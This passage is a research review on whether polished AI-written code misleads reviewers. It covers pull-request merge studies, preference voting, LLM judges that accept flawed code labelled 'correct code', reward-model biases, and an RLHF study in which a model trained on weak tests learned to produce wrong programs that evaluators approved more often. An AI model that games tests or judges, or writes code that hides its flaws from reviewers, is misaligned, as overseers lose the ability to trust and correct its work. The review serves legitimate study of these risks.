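### What separated merged from rejected performance fixes

The most detailed of these studies, *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,262 fixes meant to make software faster or less wasteful, written by six agents in 582 repositories. Like the studies by Siddiq's and Peralta's teams, it drew on AIDev, a large public collection of AI-written pull requests, so the three are not fully independent. Maintainers had merged 57% of the 1,105 fixes with a decision, and 61% of the rejections had no stated reason.

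Here too, rejected fixes had longer descriptions, with a median of 271 words against 97 for merged ones, and more headings, bullet points, emoji and promotional words. Almost all of these differences, including the one in length, disappeared when the researchers looked at Copilot, Codex and Devin separately, because each agent writes to its own template. Codex wrote about 40 words and had 73% of its fixes merged, while Copilot wrote nearly 400 and had 50% merged. The same mixture of agents probably explains part of Siddiq and colleagues' table.

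Qi and colleagues also examined decisions that people made without writing anything. Here a reviewer's first impression might matter most, since there was no discussion to change it. Maintainers silently merged 41 Copilot fixes and silently rejected 70. The two groups had descriptions of similar length, with similar numbers of headings and claims, and the changes were of similar size. They differed in these respects:

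| Silent decisions on Copilot fixes | Merged | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Repository's merge rate for other AI changes | 77% | 45% |
| Copilot changes the repository had already merged | 13 | 1.5 |
| Deletions as a share of all changed lines | 23% | 13% |

Two of these fixes had almost identical descriptions, of 477 and 480 words, each with 7 headings and 15 bullet points. One repository had merged seven of its eight other closed AI changes, and its owner merged the fix after 18 minutes. The other repository had merged two of 14 such changes, and the fix there closed after a week without a comment.

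The pattern held across all the agents. Maintainers accepted 33% of fixes in repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of their AI changes, and 84% in those that had merged over 90%. In a regression model, the style of the description barely improved the fit once the agent's identity was included. The repository's history with agents improved the fit more than any other group of factors.

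These results count against a simple polish effect, in which pull requests with longer and better-organised descriptions are merged more often. They are weaker evidence against a subtler effect, because nearly all of a single agent's descriptions are polished to a similar degree, which leaves few plain ones to compare. The silent comparison, with 41 and 70 fixes, was also too small to reliably detect differences of less than about half a standard deviation.

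A repository's history of merging an agent's changes may mask an effect of polish. If the maintainers of some repositories are easily impressed by tidy AI code, they will have merged the agent's earlier changes too. A statistical model would then attribute their next approval to that history, although the history was itself partly due to polish.

Other studies do link descriptions to merging. A 2024 study by Xiao and others, cited by Qi and colleagues, found that developers merged pull requests with Copilot-generated descriptions more often and reviewed them faster. But developers choose when to use Copilot, and a clear description can help a reviewer reach the right decision sooner. A different paper by Watanabe and others, which *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites, also reports associations between features of agents' descriptions and merging. Such associations are hard to interpret unless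 researchers compare descriptions by the same agent.

There is one hint that the code's appearance mattered. Qi and colleagues gave an AI model 40 pairs of fixes with every sign of the outcome removed. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. The model rated the merged fix easier to read and trust in 31 pairs, and chose it as the one to merge in 33.

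Surface polish probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The problems the model flagged in the rejected fix often included new caches or helper modules, which are part of the design. It also flagged exaggerated claims more often in the rejected fix's description than in the merged fix's, 14 times to 7. The model was shown the final versions of merged fixes, some of which may have become more readable during review. Its training data may also have included some of these public pull requests.

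Sometimes identical code changes have different outcomes. Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, because they duplicated some results. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. This is only one case, and the descriptions may have differed, but it resembles the experiments that change the author label on identical code.

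### Whether merged fixes worked

Researchers can check the claim behind a performance fix by running the old code and the new. Qi and colleagues did this for 30 merged fixes, running each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes. Eighteen fixes delivered the claimed improvement. Three made the software faster, but by less than the description claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower.

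The researchers also generated tests for the changed lines. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the tests revealed a change in behaviour that the description did not mention, and in ten of those the new code failed or gave a different result in normal use. One fix to a Java library replaced a simple search through a list of keys with a binary search, a standard way to speed up a search by repeatedly halving the range. The new code was 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys, but a binary search needs its keys in order, and the code missed a key if a program had inserted them in descending order. The project later fixed the bug.

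Tests made these fixes look better supported than they were. Of the 28 merged fixes whose tests could run on the old code, 17 had tests that also passed there, so those tests could not show that the fix had achieved anything. Tests are not surface polish, but a new test file and passing checks may influence a reviewer in much the same way.

Nine of the 30 merged fixes were disappointing, but calculating a false acceptance rate, the share of flawed fixes that reviewers accept, would also require knowing how many flawed fixes they rejected. Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected fixes, and the claimed improvement held up in only six. However, they selected those fixes differently, ran them fewer times and applied a different standard, so the two samples can't be combined to measure how well maintainers tell good fixes from bad.

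The merged sample also favoured small, self-contained changes, whose gains disappear easily, so its failure rate may be higher than that of merged fixes in general.

### Changes that nobody else reviewed

Polish can mislead a reviewer only if someone reviews the code. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the person who runs the agent usually opens the pull request and often merges it too. Qi and colleagues counted 306 such self-merged fixes. People merged 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of those quick merges had no human comment.

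One came from the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves in a browser. Codex had written a 19-line fix to store some calculated frequencies, so that zooming in would not require calculating them again. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```javascript
if (this.savedAudio !== audio) {
    this.frequencies = calculateFrequencies(audio);
}
```

The code looks like an ordinary cache, but nothing ever sets `savedAudio`, so the condition is always true and the program repeats the calculation each time. The owner merged the fix after four minutes, and the record can't show whether they read the code and missed the problem or never read it.

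Agarwal and colleagues studied 2,860 public repositories that had received both AI and human changes. In mid-2025, people merged over half of the AI changes without any human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, while the share for human changes stayed at about 14%. Maintainers seem to have started treating AI changes much like human ones.

That conclusion depends on how one counts. The next table gives averages over the whole period, with every project weighted equally:

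| Who reviewed the merged change | AI changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For an AI change, the person in the second row is usually the one who asked the agent to write it. If the agent counts as the author, that person is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of AI changes had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of human changes. The AI figure drops to 25.4% if the agent counts as a tool, because the same person is then checking their own work. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI or human changes are more often independently reviewed.

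Studies also conflict about whether scrutiny is growing. Yu and others found that individual reviewers of AI code approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, since a project might review a larger share of its AI changes while each reviewer looks less closely. An effect of polish would depend on how closely reviewers look, which the share of reviewed changes doesn't measure.

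### Surface plausibility

These contradictions led Agarwal and colleagues to ask what practitioners think is happening. They gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. An AI model labelled passages with short codes, each attached to a quotation. The researchers then used the codes to build, largely by hand, a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

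One factor is surface plausibility, which means that AI code is clean, polished and idiomatic. According to the theory, it reduces review depth, the attention a reviewer gives to a change, and shallower reviews catch fewer problems. One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another that senior engineers were "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs".

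Reviewers who distrust AI code read it more closely, which takes longer but catches more problems. One practitioner described treating AI code like the work of a very confident but only moderately competent junior developer. Another part of the theory is that polish reduces scepticism, because people take it as a sign of safety, and that seeing an AI model give different answers to the same request restores it. If so, polish should have less influence on reviewers who have often seen AI models fail.

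The quotations seem to describe two mechanisms. In one, reviewers pay less attention to code that looks professional. In the other, the flaw is harder to see, as in the remark that "plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones". The formal proposition includes only the first, since the whole effect comes through review depth. A rule that makes people read every line would help against inattention but might do little for flaws that are hard to see even on a careful reading. Reviewing times in Alarcon's second 2017 study offer little support for the inattention account.

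Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as a proposal and did not test any of its relationships. Their sources are arguments about code review, not verified reports of it. Some come from companies that sell review tools, and an AI model may have written others. The number of documents also doesn't measure how many reviewers were misled by polish, since writers repeat one another and people with strong opinions write more.

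More fundamentally, practitioners struggle to learn about polish from experience because, like most researchers who study real AI output, they have no plainer code to compare the AI code with. Almost every bug that a reviewer misses in AI code will be in tidy code, whether or not the tidiness contributed to the miss.

The same theory gives other reasons for shallow or ineffective reviews. Agents produce more code than reviewers have time to read, and there may be no human author who can explain why the code is the way it is. A team that began using agents would encounter these problems and the polish at the same time, so its engineers could correctly believe that they now miss more bugs but be mistaken about the cause.

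### What reviewers say and what they do

Practitioners describe a strong polish effect, but the merge records neither confirm it nor rule it out. Some of the records are consistent with it. In the repositories Agarwal and colleagues studied, people merged AI changes several times faster than human ones, and 50.2% of AI changes received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human changes. This pattern would appear if tidy code made reviewers less careful, but also if people were merging their own agents' work or if agents mostly received easy tasks.

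*Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises a contrasting result from Zhong and others, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers may have been more suspicious of the AI-generated code, or it may have needed more correction.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they decide whether an AI-written change deserves their time. They did not reject changes simply because an AI model had written them. They wanted a limited scope, reasons that showed knowledge of the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. They judged newcomers more by their participation in the current review than by the reputation on their profiles.

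The paper separates reviewability, which is whether a change gives reviewers what they need to assess it, from correctness. A correct change can be hard to review, and an unfinished one can be easy to review if its author says what is missing. When a change lacks reasons, evidence or an owner, reviewers have to work these out themselves, and the paper calls this extra work "reviewability debt". A polished description does not remove this debt, because an AI model can write a confident rationale for a change that nobody has checked.

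The paper uses signalling theory, which concerns how people judge qualities they can't observe from signs they can, to interpret these answers. A careful description, like tidy code, is a weaker sign of care now that an agent can write it with almost no human effort. Respondents' preference for someone who answers questions fits this theory, since taking part in a discussion still takes some effort, at least if people write the answers themselves.

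The respondents described stricter standards than maintainers applied in Qi and colleagues' records. They asked for evidence, but maintainers merged 55% of the performance fixes that changed a test and 58% of those that did not. Only 3% of the rejection discussions included a request for a measurement, although the changes were meant to improve measurable performance.

The survey respondents and the reviewers in the pull request records were different people, and the pull requests date from before the end of October 2025, about a year before the survey appeared. Reviewers may have become more demanding since then. But survey answers also tend to describe how people think they ought to review, and a respondent who sincerely believes in asking for evidence may still approve a tidy change without it when tired.

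## Preference votes on code and automated judges

A merge decision concerns one change, but developers of AI models more often collect preference votes, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same request. These votes determine public rankings of models, and developers train models on them. Collecting votes is slow, so many developers and researchers use an AI model as an automated judge instead. Polish could influence the people, the judges or both, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

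### How votes become scores

On a typical voting site, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the first, the second, a tie or "both bad". To turn thousands of these choices into a ranking, researchers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each AI model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

Two models of equal strength each win half the votes between them. A model with a strength lead of 0.5 wins 62% of votes, and one with a lead of 1 wins 73%. The ranking orders models by the strengths that best fit the recorded votes.

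Reward models, which predict human preferences, commonly apply the same equation to individual answers. A neural network takes a request and an answer and outputs a score that replaces β. Training adjusts the network until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers can then score new answers without collecting more votes, and use the scores to train another model.

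Nothing in the equation separates the reasons for a vote. Suppose that correctness adds 1 to a voter's score for a program and polish adds 0.5. A plain, correct program then beats a polished, flawed one 62% of the time. Now suppose another voter cares just as much about correctness but can rarely tell whether code works, so that correctness adds only 0.3. The polished, flawed program now wins 55% of the time. A reward model that fitted this second voter's choices would give polish more weight than correctness. (All these numbers are invented.)

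### Votes after running the code

Some voters would judge code better if they could see what each program does. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site that runs the code. It opened in February 2025 with ten models. Users saw the two answers side by side with the results of running them, such as a web page, a game or text. They could click through each program, edit its code and run it again before voting. The site showed nothing until both programs had finished, so that the faster model would not gain an advantage.

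In five months the site recorded 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. Participants were unpaid and included 15 volunteers with programming experience whom the researchers had recruited. After the researchers dropped conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no code ran, 4,731 votes remained, with at least 700 for each model.

To check the votes, two experienced programmers independently judged a random sample of 470 pairs. They ran all the code and had up to ten minutes for each vote. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). But the experts, like the voters, stated preferences instead of checking the programs against thorough tests, so their agreement doesn't show that the voters picked the correct program.

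Running a program mainly reveals faults that a user can see. The researchers logged clicks and key presses in 5,557 sessions, 72% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. In that time, a user could notice a dead button but would probably not try the input that triggers an SQL injection. "Both bad" votes also counted as ties in the ranking, so a pair of broken programs had the same effect as a pair of excellent ones. The ranking therefore cannot show how often voters would accept flawed code.

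The output's appearance was often part of the task. Web design accounted for 36% of requests and games for 16%. One user tested an event planner and asked for more emojis and brighter colours because the interface looked boring. Code has to do something different to produce a more attractive page, so the page's appearance isn't surface polish. Letting people run the code may therefore shift some of their attention from the code's appearance to its output's.

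Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to run code to judge it reliably. The votes they collected can't test this, because they kept only conversations in which code ran and so had no comparison group of people who only read the code. They did make this comparison for AI judges, and 13 of 15 matched the human votes more often when they also received the results of running the code. GPT-4o's agreement, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. But the voters had seen those results too, so a judge with the same information would probably agree with them more often even if the voters had chosen the better-looking page.

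### What predicts the votes

Rankings of models by votes and by tests can differ considerably. BigCodeArena's vote-based ranking had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, a general voting site, but only 0.43 with BigCodeBench, which tests Python programs automatically. The tasks and languages also differed, and there were only ten models, so polish is just one of several possible reasons for the lower correlation.

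In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed that the missing factor is instruction following. They wrote 30 instructions about how code should be written, each with an automatic check. Some instructions were to keep lines under a certain length, limit the number of branches in a function and use a particular documentation format. They added them to everyday programming tasks from BigCodeBench and contest problems from another benchmark, and tested 31 models.

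Each model received one score for correctness, the share of original problems it solved, and another for how often it obeyed a single added instruction. The researchers combined the scores as

α × instruction following + (1 − α) × correctness

and compared the result with the models' ratings in the coding section of LMArena, which rest on more than 800,000 votes. The combination predicted the ratings better than either score alone. For the everyday tasks, the best α was 0.4 when the researchers correlated the ratings themselves and 0.7 when they correlated only the order of the models. Instruction following was the better single predictor for everyday tasks and correctness the better one for contest problems.

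Part of this result is automatic. The researchers chose α using the same 31 models and allowed it to be 0 or 1, so the best combination could never do worse than either score alone. Two imperfect measures of a model's general ability would also tend to predict its rating better together than separately, even if voters cared only about correctness.

The result also provides little evidence about polish that nobody requested. A model that uses the requested documentation format is correctly following an instruction, and some of the instructions, such as those on error handling, can change what the code does. LMArena's default ratings already use style control, which adjusts statistically for features such as length and formatting, although Zhong and colleagues report the same conclusions without it.

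The experiment found that style requirements can reduce correctness. When the models received five added instructions all at once, they solved on average about 6% fewer everyday tasks than they did without them. When they received the instructions one at a time, they solved about 9% fewer. Claude 4 Opus was an exception and did slightly better with all five at once. If voters reward both correctness and style, a model that follows style instructions could therefore gain votes for style while losing votes for correctness.

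### How much experts disagree

Programmers don't all like the same style. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked 73 programmers to compare 2,944 pairs of Python solutions. The two solutions in each pair were meant to work equally well but differed in one respect, which the researchers pointed out to the raters. Three people rated each pair from 0, a strong preference for the first solution, to 5, a strong preference for the second. This table shows the average gap between two people's ratings of the same pair:

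| What differed | Pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of commenting | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity (division into functions and classes) | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity (time and memory needed) | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | 442 | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 2,944 | 1.74 |

If everyone picked one of the six ratings at random, the average gap would be 1.94, so the raters disagreed about commenting almost as much as people answering at random would. They may still have answered carefully, since people with strong but opposite tastes would also produce a large gap. For one pair of Fibonacci programs, one rater gave the heavily commented version a 5 and the other two gave it a 1.

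Commenting is the only one of the four that is clearly surface polish. Complexity affects how fast a program runs, and the readability pairs were separately written programs. The raters also didn't have to judge correctness. The Fibonacci program with fewer comments, as printed, crashes on an input of 0, but the raters had no particular reason to look for this.

Strong disagreement among voters makes pooled votes harder to interpret. If half the voters strongly prefer heavy commenting and half strongly dislike it, comments could decide many individual votes and still have almost no effect on a ranking. Finding no average preference for comments would therefore not show that voters ignored them.

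### Altering code of known correctness

Researchers can test automated judges more directly than they can test people, because thousands of programs would tire a human reviewer but not an automated one. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the experiment that is missing for human reviewers. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages. For each problem, they selected one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by people, and deleted the comments.

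They then made altered copies of every program without changing what it did. Some copies had a new comment, and others had new variable names or an extra function that the program never used. Eight AI models read the problem and the code, reasoned step by step, and decided whether each program was correct, without tests or reference solutions.

In this table, which shows GPT-4o's results for Python, H is again the share of correct code accepted and F the share of flawed code accepted. The values of d′ (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold) can be calculated from the published accuracies:

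| Change to the code | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 1.36 | −0.34 |
| The comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 1.44 | −0.70 |
| A comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% | 1.29 | −0.37 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 1.28 | −0.50 |
| An unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 1.21 | −0.16 |
| A comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 1.38 | −0.14 |
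| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 1.20 | 0.33 |

The changes mostly moved the threshold for accepting a program. With the comment "correct code", GPT-4o accepted 49% of flawed programs instead of 37%, but it also accepted more correct ones, and its d′ did not fall. With 200 programs of each kind, the differences in d′ could be due to chance. Overall accuracy fell by only 2 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of this shift.

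The same comment raised the false acceptance rate of all four judges in the paper's main results, by 7 to 25 percentage points depending on the judge and the language. The effect was largest for Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, which accepted 41.9% of flawed Python programs, up from 16.5%. Comments that credited an expert had small effects that differed in direction from judge to judge. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Comments describing the wrong task changed accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 points for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

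The phrase "Correct code" resembles the false claim in the SQL injection example that `username` "has already been validated". The comment experiments with human participants did not test this kind of assurance.

The other changes fit the usual idea of polish less well. Random 24-letter names make code harder for a person to read, yet they made GPT-4o accept flawed programs more often. In a follow-up, Gemini 2.0 Flash was more lenient with random names as short as two letters than with the original human-chosen names, but stricter with single random letters. Adding eight unused functions raised its false acceptance rate from 36.5% to 53.4%. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat long names as a sign of sophistication and long code as a sign of quality, but the experiment doesn't establish why the verdicts changed.

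As a remedy, the researchers asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. Only the prompt changed, so the judge still had to predict what the code would do. The comment "correct code" then raised false acceptance by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, and comments about the wrong task had much less effect. However, the judge's accuracy on unaltered code fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, and its d′ fell from about 1.18 to 0.87.

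The published figures measure changes in overall accuracy, so they may understate how unstable individual verdicts were. If a new comment made a judge accept ten more correct programs but reject ten other correct ones, its accuracy would stay the same. The judges are also several generations old. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the newer ones, was slightly more robust than the rest, and current models may be more robust still.

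### Human-written code and equivalent rewrites

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, counted how often rewriting a function without changing what it did changed an automated judge's verdict. They started with 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo had accepted. Then they rewrote each one, for example by renaming a variable, swapping two independent lines or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

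Some of those reversals may have had nothing to do with the rewriting. Models can give different answers to the same question, and the researchers had selected functions that the judge accepted the first time. To isolate the effect of the rewriting, they would also have needed to resubmit the original functions.

In the main part of the study, eight models judged functions written by people and by the models themselves, with test results as the ground truth. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted half of the flawed Java code and 72% of the correct code. That gives a d′ of about 0.58, close to the 0.62 for the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, though the two studies used very different material.

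The researchers also report that the judges underrated human-written code, but no judge could have overrated it, because the researchers kept only problems whose human-written solution passed the tests. For each judge, they subtracted the share of functions that were correct from the share that the judge accepted. The average difference across the eight judges was −0.37 for human-written Java code and positive for code by each of the eight models. Since all the human-written code was correct, −0.37 means that the judges wrongly rejected an average of 37% of it. Much of the model-written code failed the tests, so the judges had many chances to overrate it.

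A fairer comparison uses only correct code, and it still suggests a bias against human-written code. GPT-4-turbo accepted 53% of the correct human-written Java functions but 72% of all the correct ones, so it must have accepted more than 72% of the correct model-written functions. These may have been easier to judge, since models are more likely to solve simpler problems. Crupi and colleagues think human code may look less natural to a model than code by other models. This resembles the idea that people find familiar code easier to accept, but the experiment didn't measure familiarity.

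### Reward models and writing style

Most of the evidence on style bias in reward models comes from prose. In a 2024 paper on format bias, Zhang and others reported that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured answers with lists, bold text, links and emojis. They studied chat answers, where formatting means something different from the layout of code.

More recent reward models don't simply prefer longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

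The oldest of the five did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but it preferred the correct answer more often when that answer was padded. Several newer reward models were instead more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this sometimes went too far. A developer who relied on the older findings and added a penalty for length could therefore make a current reward model worse.

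On questions of mathematics and general knowledge, all five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Their accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained such a hedge. If this preference for confidence extends to code, they would favour a comment that an input is safe over a comment that the author hasn't checked. But none of these tests used code, so this is only a reasonable guess.

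Fein and colleagues reduced some of the biases without retraining the reward model. For hedging, they compared the model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers, found the direction in which the two differed on average, and removed the component along that direction before the model calculated its score. The method worked for length, hedging and the order of answers. It worked less well for a reward model's tendency to favour the writing style of particular AI models. Such a style is probably closer to the mixture of features that makes code look polished.

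### Whether judges resemble people

Automated judges agree only moderately with human preferences. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, judges could choose the first answer, the second or a tie, and the best judge agreed with the voters 66.2% of the time. The two experts who rechecked the votes agreed with them at least 80% of the time. Either bias or a weaker understanding of the programs could explain some of the difference between the judge and the experts.

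Mokhova and colleagues found that agreement on average can hide disagreement about particular programs. They had five AI models rate the same pairs as the experts. GPT-5 mini's ratings had almost the same overall spread as the experts' ratings, but on individual pairs they were 1.85 points away from the experts' average. Judges can also respond to things unrelated to the code, such as the order of the options. When the researchers swapped two options, GPT-5 mini kept its original choice 63% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 35%. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, always chose by position, so it never kept its original choice.

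An automated judge's bias is therefore not evidence that human reviewers share it. Random variable names made GPT-4o more likely to accept code, but the programmers in Ryan and colleagues' experiment were slightly less willing to use code with readability faults. A comment that says "correct code" might well sway people, but it might also make them suspicious, and testing more AI models can't settle which.

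The bias still matters wherever an automated judge's score replaces a human decision. A developer who uses GPT-4o to rank models will overrate a model that labels its own code as correct, even if the label wouldn't fool any programmer. If the developer also trains on those scores, the model could learn to add the label.

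## Whether training on approval rewards polish over correctness

Many developers train coding models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for the same request, each program receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to write more programs like the high-scoring ones. When the reward is human approval and polish makes approval more likely, the model may get a higher reward by tidying its programs than by correcting them. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

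### A worked example

Take the invented approval rates from the signal detection example. When polish lowers reviewers' threshold, approval rises from 80% to 90% for correct programs and from 30% to 48% for flawed ones. If 40% of a model's programs are correct, its average approval is:

Plain: 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.50

Polished: 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.648

Polishing every program raises the average reward by 0.148, to 0.648, without fixing any bugs. To earn the same reward with plain code, the model would have to get about 70% of its programs right. Learning to add comments and longer names is presumably much easier than learning to solve another 30% of the problems.

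Polish also weakens the incentive to fix bugs. Correcting a plain program raises its chance of approval by 0.50, from 0.30 to 0.80, but correcting a polished one raises it by only 0.42. By a rough calculation, a developer would need about 30% more verdicts to measure the smaller increase with the same relative precision.

The example assumes that approval is the whole reward, that reviewers don't grow wary of polish, and that the model's programs differ in how polished they are. The last assumption may often be false today. Training can only reinforce differences between the programs a model writes, so if all of them are already tidy and well commented, polish doesn't affect which ones are reinforced. Correct programs would still receive a reward 0.42 higher than flawed ones, so training would favour correctness.

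The argument also fails if reviewers run the code and see the bug, however polished the code looks. Thorough tests remove the incentive to favor polish over correctness, because names and comments don't affect test results.

Polish may also change how well reviewers tell correct code from flawed code. The other invented cases give these average approvals:

| Invented case | 40% of programs correct | 70% of programs correct |
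|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Polished code, lower threshold | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Polished code, worse discrimination | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Polished code, better discrimination | 0.47 | 0.68 |

When most programs are flawed, polish that hides bugs earns the most approval, followed by plain code, then polish that makes bugs easier to see. This order reverses once a little over 55% of the programs are correct. Training a weak model on approval could therefore discourage the kind of polish that helps reviewers most.

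### Training on the two easiest tests

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this argument on code, although its experiment did not reward polish. It tests whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of approval-based training, makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice.

The researchers started with a small version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open-weight coding model, and trained it to imitate reference solutions from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The usual next step is to train a reward model on human verdicts, but they had too few of these for programming. In a pilot study, their evaluators had often checked programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if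 it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, defined as the two that programs from the initial model had passed most often.

This substitute correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The full set of tests correlated with them less well (0.49).

An invented example shows how a program can earn this reward without being correct. Suppose the task is to print the largest sum of any two numbers in a list:

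```python
numbers = list(map(int, input().split()))
print(numbers[-2] + numbers[-1])
```

The program adds the last two numbers instead of the two largest, so it is right whenever the two largest come at the end. It passes easy tests such as `1 2 3` and `2 5`, and a reviewer who tries `1 2 3 4` also sees the right answer, but it fails on `9 8 1`. If the two easiest tests are sorted lists, the program gets the same reward as a correct one.

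In the main study, ten students with Python experience judged programs that the model had written, before and after training, for a sample of 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9, and a wrong one earned $1. The students did not know which version of the model had written a program, and no student saw the same problem twice.

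| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs approved | | 14.3 points higher |
| Share of programs correct | | Barely changed |
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Time per program | 540 s | 558 s |

The false acceptance rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the problems are equally hard in both columns. With about 100 such problems, the 18.3-point rise has a rough 95% interval of 5 to 32 points. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few people the average increase was only just significant (p = 0.049). The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being careless.

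The published changes also suggest that the evaluators became worse at telling correct programs from flawed ones, rather than simply more lenient. If q is the share of programs that are correct and H is the share of correct programs that evaluators approve, then the approval rate minus the evaluators' error rate equals q(2H − 1). The approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so this quantity hardly changed. Since q hardly changed either, H must have stayed about the same while evaluators approved a larger share of the flawed programs.

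### Wrong programs that were harder to read

The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read than the initial model's. They used fewer helper functions to divide the program into parts, and their control flow was more complex, with more branches and nested loops. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on tests. Each evaluator wrote three to five, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them, whereas the initial model's typically failed the first.

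In one pair of programs, the initial model's passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The initial model's program had its main check in a separate function, where evaluators easily found its mistake. The trained model's program had no helper functions and passed every test its evaluator tried. Wen and colleagues also found that the trained model made fewer of the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

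Tidy structure is part of surface polish, so the wrong programs had become less polished in this respect. The reward couldn't have directly favoured better names or comments because it depended only on two test results. The study is therefore evidence that a model can learn to exploit a substitute for approval and that the result can mislead real people, but it doesn't show that models learn polish.

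The result also does not confirm that approval rewards code that hides bugs. For that to happen, reviewers would have to approve a program because they missed its flaw, and the training did not use reviewers' verdicts. The loss of readability must have had another cause. For example, programs that work only on simple inputs may tend to have more special cases.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version with a reward of 1 only for programs that passed all the APPS tests. Evaluators judged its programs on 160 of the 250 problems. Its correctness rose, false acceptance increased much less than under the two-test reward, and the evaluators' confidence matched their accuracy better. This comparison is the best support for the researchers' explanation because it changes only the thoroughness of the tests. But they give no readability figures for these programs, so we don't know whether better tests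 also prevented the denser code.

### Truncated problems and short programs

The training setup may have favoured dense code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the published training code and found that it cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. About a third of the programming problems were longer than that (the critique gives both 30% and 35%), so the model sometimes had to solve a problem without seeing all of it.

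The code also limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. A program that ran over the limit would be incomplete and would probably fail its tests, which created an incentive for compact code, for example by leaving out helper functions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have made the programs harder for people to understand.

The critics did not retrain the programming model without these limits or repeat the human study, so this explanation is plausible but untested. If the version trained on all the tests had the same limits, they also can't easily explain why that version misled evaluators less often. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect on programming.

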